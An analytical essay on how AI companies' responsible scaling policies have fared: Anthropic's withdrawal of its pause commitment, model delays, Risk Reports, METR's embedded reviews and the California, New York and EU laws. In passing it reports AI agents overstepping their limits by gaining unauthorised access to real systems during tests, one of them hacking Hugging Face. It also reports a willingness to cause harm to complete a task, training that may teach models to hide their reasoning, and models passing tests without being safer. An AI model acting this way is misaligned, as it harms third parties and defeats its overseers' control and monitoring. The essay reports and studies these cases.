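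This is a credible admission from someone inside the company, and the difficulty of the decisions supports it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI-research thresholds, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

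But the argument does not show that Anthropic had to drop the penalty. Any rule with a severe penalty gives people a reason to deny that they have triggered it, and the usual remedy is to have someone else decide. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and let an outside body judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisation does this kind of work. That was a good reason to start with trials, but it applies equally to Risk Reports, which Anthropic also writes itself and which are now the main replacement for the commitment.

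### A promise that was about to become expensive

The third reason is that Anthropic could not meet some of the old requirements alone. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

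According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the matching defences in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

The timing of the withdrawal is the most damaging fact for the old commitment. The promise was easy to keep while the required safeguards were within reach, as they were for ASL-3 in 2025. Anthropic withdrew it once the company could see that keeping it might mean a long halt. Since a company doesn't need a promise to do what it already wants to do, a promise to pause is useful mainly in that situation.

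Karnofsky denies that the rewrite was a reaction to sudden danger. He had pushed for it since February 2025 and thinks that waiting until the last moment would have been worse because it would have signaled that companies scrap their commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He is probably right about the signal. Withdrawing early gave governments and other companies time to adjust, and it was more honest than waiting for a model to cross the threshold. But Anthropic still withdrew the commitment because of the downsides it expected from keeping it.

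### Did Anthropic break its word?

People who know the policy well disagree about this, and several of them have a stake in the answer.

| Speaker | Position | Reading of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Runs the forum LessWrong | Anthropic broke a promise that it should never have made |
| Holden Karnofsky | Works at Anthropic, led the rewrite and is married to the company's president | The plan always depended on policy action, though Anthropic gave a stronger impression |
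| Evan Hubinger | Researcher at Anthropic | The original plan needed regulation that is now very unlikely, so the company has turned to transparency |
| Mowshowitz | Independent writer | An open retreat is better than a silent one, but Anthropic has lost trust |
| Williams and Freund | Researchers at GovAI | Rather negative at first, more positive after studying the new policy |

As evidence, Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some said the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Habryka exempts Karnofsky, who he says had given him a consistent account over time.

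These are recollections, but one exchange from 2023 is in writing. Someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied, as Mowshowitz records, that the critic had plainly not read it and that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and that he never claimed Anthropic would not change them.

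Karnofsky's reply is defensible if taken literally, but it misses Habryka's concern. Habryka argues that if a company's leaders can rewrite a condition when they dislike the result, the real condition is whether they think pausing is a good idea. Karnofsky objects that revising the policy was never so easy, since this rewrite took about a year of hard work. That work did make the policy harder to change, but it all took place inside the company, and people outside had no say in it.

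Karnofsky's own record is better. When a commenter quoted his earlier essay, in which companies promise to delay development "if needed", Karnofsky pointed out that he had also recommended escape clauses there for cases where less careful rivals are close to overtaking them. He had also argued from the beginning that RSPs would work by building support for regulation.

Hubinger's explanation is harder to assess. The original plan did depend on regulation, but governments have taken some action. Another commenter asked why the European Union's code of practice did not count, since companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The companies still judge this themselves, so the code falls short of what Hubinger had hoped for.

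Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old commitment for its own sake. Habryka thinks the company should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but that the RSP would be a strange reason to do so. Mowshowitz accepts that withdrawing a bad promise can be right, but still wants the company to face consequences for having made it. Otherwise, companies could gain trust with promises and lose nothing by dropping them.

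Williams and Freund became more positive for a similar reason. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They mainly worry that other developers will copy the retreat without the added transparency. Other developers may have had little to retreat from, however. According to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a robust commitment against releasing models that it judges highly dangerous.

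The episode partly supports the charge of safety-washing. People believed that the policy bound Anthropic more tightly than it did. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for that impression, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct it. Anthropic benefited from the impression, at least in recruitment.

The evidence that Anthropic meant to deceive is weaker. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, so at least one senior employee seems to have believed in them. His colleague Sam Bowman says the company misjudged what the political environment would be by now. A company that cared only about appearances could also have avoided the bad headlines by keeping the promise and leaving the higher safety levels vague. But employees' sincerity does not prove what the leadership intended, and a false assurance does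 the same harm to those who rely on it whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic held back a model anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay, which the company may extend in January if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory.

Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's public release and limits on its use by employees. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the company pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote of pausing general releases because the classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough, and separately of delaying full internal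 use of a frontier model, so there may have been more than one delay.

Anthropic's decision to delay for six weeks supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without a binding promise. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. The delay also weakens the claim that slowing down alone would do a company too much damage, at least over a few weeks. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is very different from the multi-year halt that Karnofsky feared.

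Amodei still describes pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is the closest it now comes to a general pause commitment. However, he wants a law for the industry that could block the training and deployment of new models until developers have matching safeguards, and Johnson reports that he prefers this to limits on computing power. Such a law would be close to the promise that Anthropic dropped, but it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

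He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough measure of how much the company will do alone.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to qualify, but Anthropic has not decided when the delay will end.

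## Have the policies changed what companies do?

A policy that exists only for show should require little sacrifice from the company that wrote it. The strongest evidence that a policy is more than show is therefore a large sacrifice that the company would not have made without it. Anthropic's six-week delay probably involved some sacrifice, but no published policy required it, so it is weak evidence of what policies achieve. Such a sacrifice can still show that a company is sincere.

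### The biology safeguards

The clearest case of a policy changing a company's conduct is Anthropic's switch to ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic called the step precautionary, but version 2.2 of its policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model had not.

Most of the work came before the switch. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy before he led the rewrite, believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak (that is, to get around their safeguards) without something very like the RSP. He says researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to make the models resist jailbreaks.

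The classifiers then needed help from many teams that had other priorities. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and checked that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal that everyone knew the leadership supported, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the result would have been weak.

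The policy also made the safeguards harder to loosen. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when someone proposes changing a classifier or an exemption, colleagues often point out that they will have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky has an obvious interest in this story, but he also describes where the policy worked badly. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its network. He worries that this drew effort away from duller work that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Some staff thought the ASL-3 security standard required stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others interpreted it less strictly. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the less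 strict interpretation without the limits on data.

The biology filters have also had a commercial cost. Dario Amodei counts them among Anthropic's expensive safety decisions, and says the company has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. But by February 2026, after nine months and a well-funded controlled trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, and Karnofsky is unsure that the effort was justified. This doubt counts against the charge of safety-washing, because a company that cared only about appearances could have used it as an excuse to relax the filters.

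The policy did much less at the higher safety levels. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of its ASL-3 work. The goals seemed so distant that staff could either pursue long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. On this evidence, the RSP changed Anthropic's conduct when its requirements were difficult but achievable, but Anthropic revised the policy when they were out of reach.

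### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026, except that it released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Amodei lists the delay among the decisions that cost Anthropic most. This is plausible, because the company did not sell its best model to most of its customers for about four months.

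However, none of the policies in force during those months required it. Version 2.2, which applied until 24 February, obliged Anthropic only to test for hacking ability and consider restricting access, and version 3.0 dropped both requirements. Version 3.0 still promised delays, but only for models that had crossed the AI-research threshold, and Anthropic said its models had not crossed it.

The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but poor evidence that its policy makes it do so. Years of working under the RSP may well have given Anthropic the testers, classifiers and habits that made a delay possible, but a company could have built all of these without a published policy.

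Anthropic also may not have acted purely out of caution. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Giving everyone a powerful hacking tool would also have risked lawsuits and a hostile response from governments.

### OpenAI slows down

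On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The month before, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also delayed the release of a model for a safety review.

OpenAI's framework may have contributed to this. It has a cyber threshold, and OpenAI classified its Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181*. That is the framework's highest level, and version 2 calls for safeguards while such a model is still in development. OpenAI still planned to release Astra widely. Its policy therefore covered a dangerous hacking model, which Anthropic's did not, but an agent that has just broken into another company is a reason to slow down with or without a policy.

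Anthropic reported similar trouble in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies then reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. She attributes the slowdowns to the incidents. If she is right, companies showed some of their most costly restraint of 2026 because things had already gone wrong, whereas if-then commitments were supposed to make them act before that happened.

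### Missed deadlines and missing reports

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR has found frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories. The others faced no formal penalty because the commitments did not include one. xAI produced a draft in time for the summit and said a revised version would follow within three months, but did not publish one until August.

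Some developers have also released models without the safety reports outsiders expected at launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and took several weeks to publish a model card.

These lapses differ in seriousness. A late report does not show that the tests were late, and OpenAI's explanation may have been correct. But a company that decides for itself which models need a report can skip one whenever it is in a hurry. Publishing a document on time is also one of the easiest safety commitments to keep, so companies that fail to do it give outsiders little reason to trust their harder promises.

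Anthropic has admitted to lapses of its own. In its first year under the RSP, it finished one set of evaluations three days late and left out techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The public knows about these lapses mainly because Anthropic disclosed them, so counting admitted breaches would make the most candid company look the worst.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) systematically graded the public conduct of sixteen companies against eight promises that developers had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

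The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret, so a zero does not prove that its weights were easy to steal. The companies' promises to the White House also covered more than safety frameworks do, including research on social harms. The scores still show that companies with the same promises behaved very differently, as one would expect if a company's own priorities matter more than the promise.

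### What Anthropic's Risk Reports have disclosed

The policies have had a clearer effect on what Anthropic publishes. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. The report described this assessment as practice for obligations that the RSP might later impose, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now has to make such assessments regularly in its Risk Reports.

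Anthropic has used these reports to disclose unflattering facts about itself. In its 186-page August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the hacking incidents, SiliconANGLE reported. It also revealed two unreleased successors to its Mythos 5 model, one of which its staff were already using heavily. According to Mowshowitz, the report also covered agents that had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training that might have taught models to disguise their reasoning. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it did not have to.

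#### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have accepted Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its arguments for them. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Among other things, it objected to a staff survey about how much the model helped with research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

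The same thing happened in October with the August report's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

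The defence of safety policies is weaker if the risk is low because models are still too weak to do much harm. In that case, Anthropic's policy has not yet been needed to keep the risk low, and the low risk becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the criticism to be published.

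### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and urged every leading developer to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff now have company computers, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

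OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Outside scrutiny had already brought another hacking incident to light before these terms began. In August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts of the known incidents to share with METR, it found a set that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, the company reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

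METR's work also revealed that Anthropic described the pace of its research differently in public and in private. The public version of the August report said the speed-up was less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low. The public figure was therefore not false, but the public report expressed more certainty than the private one.

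Even with the new access, outsiders often have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check them. Readers of its November assessment could not see most of the best evidence. METR may say whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether the findings depend on the redacted material, which at least tells readers how much they are missing.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those people. Professional rules would bar an accountant from auditing a company that employed the accountant's partner or housemate. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it for money or operations, but this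 does not cover friendships.

Gyges wrote a month before the new terms, and METR's blunt reviews suggest that it is more independent than its social ties would imply. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can punish the bank. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic does not have to act on it.

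Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. An evaluator with full access whose reports are heavily redacted would meet only part of that standard.

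### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done that troubled him. Amodei replied at length with his own list. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer | Bearing on safety policies |
|---|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips | Ordinary business | None |
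| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business | None directly |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Relevant to the AI-research threshold |
| Heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business | Relevant to the AI-research threshold |
| Version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the promise to stop | Needed for flexibility | Direct |
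| A weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use of models | Needed for flexibility | Direct |
| A letter to Congress that put the hacking incidents down to a misconfiguration | Could have been handled better | Candour about the risks that the policy covers |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | Helps to explain why Anthropic will not promise to pause |
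| A draft bill that would override parts of state law | Could have been handled better | Concerns regulation |

Amodei added that the first four items came before his call for the industry to slow down. This fairly answers a charge of hypocrisy but does not address the policy. The RSP's AI-research threshold is meant to catch Anthropic handing more research to Claude, and the company declared that threshold met about two weeks after the exchange.

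The letter to Congress matters less than the rewrite, but Anthropic's own findings count against it. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did, and later backed away from that claim. At the end of August, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A model can have both problems without misaligned goals in the sense of a lasting aim of causing harm, so the letter may have been technically defensible, but it was more reassuring than the evidence warranted.

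Much of Amodei's list is not evidence about the policies' effects either. Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War, supported export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These decisions may well have been expensive, and they make it harder to believe that Anthropic cares only about money, but a company with no safety framework could have made all of them. Amodei's support for California's SB 53 and his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* concern regulation. The remaining items are the biology filters, the reports on Anthropic's models and the Mythos delay. Of these, the RSP required only the filters and some of the reports.

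### The race to the top

More fundamentally, Amodei answered that much of what Calvin criticised follows from a strategy Anthropic has had for years, which he calls the "race to the top". The idea is that when a company shows it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, customers, employees and governments expect the same of its rivals, who can no longer say the safeguards are impractical. Amodei says he has repeatedly learned that this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. On that view, the chips and computing deals are part of the safety strategy because they keep Anthropic at the frontier.

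Anthropic's example seems to have influenced other developers, which adopted frameworks and bioweapons classifiers after it did. OpenAI also announced embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic, but it may have been responding more to the government than to Anthropic. Anthropic notes that it had signed a White House accord in September in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI signed the accord too.

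This argument can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic in the lead. If safety depends on being at the frontier, then any safeguard that would make the company fall behind is bad for safety, however much it reduces the risk from Anthropic's own models. The strategy can therefore spread safeguards that rivals can copy without losing much, such as classifiers and reports, but it gives no company a reason to stop development. Rivals can also copy Anthropic's speed. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast as the year before.

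## Did the policies become a basis for law, as their defenders said they would?

A race to the top affects only the companies that choose to take part. The people who first promoted responsible scaling policies were counting on governments to bind the rest. They expected companies to try out the rules and legislators to then make the ones that worked compulsory. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most capable models, so this prediction can now be checked against those laws.

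### The pilot argument

Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the thinking behind RSPs, argued in 2023 that they made good regulation more likely but could not replace it, because some companies would never adopt voluntary policies, nobody would oversee them properly, and the public should demand more safety than developers would choose for themselves. A sufficiently competent state, he wrote, would regulate immediately. In the meantime, he expected RSPs to show legislators what companies could already do, win acceptance for the idea that serious precautions might be necessary, and give people practice in the procedures a regulator would need. He added that he would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder.

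Christiano said he was not an expert on policy and relied partly on the impressions of people who knew more. He had mostly recommended RSPs where he thought the likely alternative was less action. Critics such as Habryka compared RSPs with direct limits on AI development, so the two sides often addressed different questions.

Evan Hubinger made a more political version of the case. He called RSPs "pauses done right" because they state what would end a pause as well as what would start one. He thought companies and governments would agree to them more readily than to an immediate halt, since the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and that early agreements would make later ones easier. He cited research showing that American presidents' victories in Congress tend to lead to further victories instead of using up their influence. This is weak evidence about AI, because a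 president who has won one vote usually wants to win the next, while a company that has helped to pass a mild law may not want a stricter one.

Together, the two men's arguments describe four steps, and each depends on an assumption:

1. Companies write policies and try them out. Most leading developers have to take part and promise the right things. Hubinger wanted outside auditors, and an explicit gap in each policy for the safety tests that nobody had yet invented for the most dangerous models.
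2. The policies converge on a shared practice. Companies have to copy the best policy, not the least demanding one.
3. Governments make the practice compulsory. Hubinger thought they were good at this when 80% of an industry had committed itself and the other 20% was charging ahead. The practice has to be good enough for the 80%, too.
4. Legislators strengthen the law as models become more dangerous. They need both the will and the time.

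Simeon Campos objected mainly to the last step. If the risks rose as soon as he expected, a weak first law might still be the only one in force.

### What the laws took and what they added

California's SB 53 draws most clearly on the companies' policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's findings, in which legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. This is close to what Christiano had predicted. The policies showed that the practice was feasible, and their shortcomings gave legislators a reason to act.

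The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for the model's weights, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

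Legislators also added duties that not every company had adopted voluntarily. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

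New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and she signed those on 27 March 2026. As the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version copies California's wording on frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates a state office that can write further rules.

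The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any company had published a safety framework. The final Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The companies' influence is more visible in the Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet those duties. Williams and Freund note that the reports it calls for contain much of the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

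| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Taken from company frameworks | Risk assessments, safeguards and reports on both | A published framework with thresholds, safeguards and governance | The same, in California's wording |
| Main additions | Official inspection of models | Incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal risks, whistleblower protection | Incident reports within 72 hours, an office that can write rules |
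| Who decides how much danger is too much? | The company, though officials can investigate | The company | The company |
| Largest fine | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials keep a model off the market? | Yes | No | No |

Europe differs from the American states in the last two rows. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its fines also grow with a company's sales. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, a 3% fine would be $600 million, six hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

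### The first tests

Safety frameworks were supposed to prevent events like the hacking incidents of summer 2026, which showed how little the new laws covered. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, California decided that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

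This is unsurprising given how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the definition.

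Earlier drafts of California's bill covered more incidents, but an Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Companies therefore don't have to report many of the near misses that would give the state early warning. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, because its law defines incidents in much the same way.

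Another test concerned the duty of companies to comply with their own frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company said it would put each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had found no such tiers for the three major models OpenAI had released since publishing the framework.

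OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just illustrated. The accusation comes from a campaign group, and no court has ruled on it. If the group is right about all three releases, and each counts as one violation, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million. Still, because OpenAI had made a specific promise in a legally required document, outsiders could check whether the company had kept its promise and ask the attorney general to act.

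#### The European inquiry

European officials have gone further. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Under a purely voluntary system, the companies could have declined to provide more.

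The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission then asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

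The inquiry may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it doesn't, Europe can keep a dangerous model off the market but may have little power over one that does damage before its release.

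### Why companies now have two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety frameworks, not the single, legally binding one they would have if the pilot policies had simply become law. Anthropic kept the RSP as its voluntary policy and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties.

In its announcement, Anthropic described much of the new framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also explains how Anthropic assigns models to tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

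The legal documents cover some risks that the voluntary ones don't. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, which its RSP no longer does, and OpenAI's covers loss of control, which its voluntary one leaves out. European law probably explains some of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists all four of OpenAI's categories among the dangers for developers to address.

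A framework can cover more dangers without making stronger promises about each one. Nathan Calvin complained to Dario Amodei that the compliance framework was weaker than the RSP and did not commit Anthropic to anything on the internal use of its models. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages risks from internal use and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. But a company can describe an approach without promising a particular safeguard or saying when it would stop.

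Amodei replied that Anthropic needed flexibility, the same reason he gave for rewriting the RSP. His argument has some merit. If every ambitious goal in a voluntary policy became a legal duty, a company could be fined for trying something difficult and failing, and its lawyers would advise it to promise less. With separate documents, the company can keep ambitious goals in one and enforceable minimums in the other.

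However, flexible rules are poorly suited to internal use. Anthropic's staff were heavily using one of its unreleased models by August 2026, and the hacks happened during tests, before any customer was involved. Readers of the RSP may also be wrong to assume that the law enforces it. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, and for materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear. It is much less clear that the state could fine Anthropic for missing a goal in the RSP.

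### Did the pilots work, or did the companies write their own law?

On one reading, the policies worked as pilots for regulation. Publishing a framework was voluntary in 2023 and is now a legal duty for the largest developers. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* described the bill's requirements as not "exactly groundbreaking" because most leading companies had agreed to similar things in Seoul, though the bill would add penalties. Legislators would have had more trouble answering the objection that the requirements were impossible if no company had tried them.

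Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, took the other view, saying of SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Suppose company A promises in its framework not to release a model until an outside laboratory has approved its biology safeguards, while company B promises only to apply "appropriate" safeguards. Both then release the same model with the same untested safeguards. A has broken the law, but B probably hasn't. The law punishes A for making the more useful promise, which gives A a reason to make a vaguer one next time.

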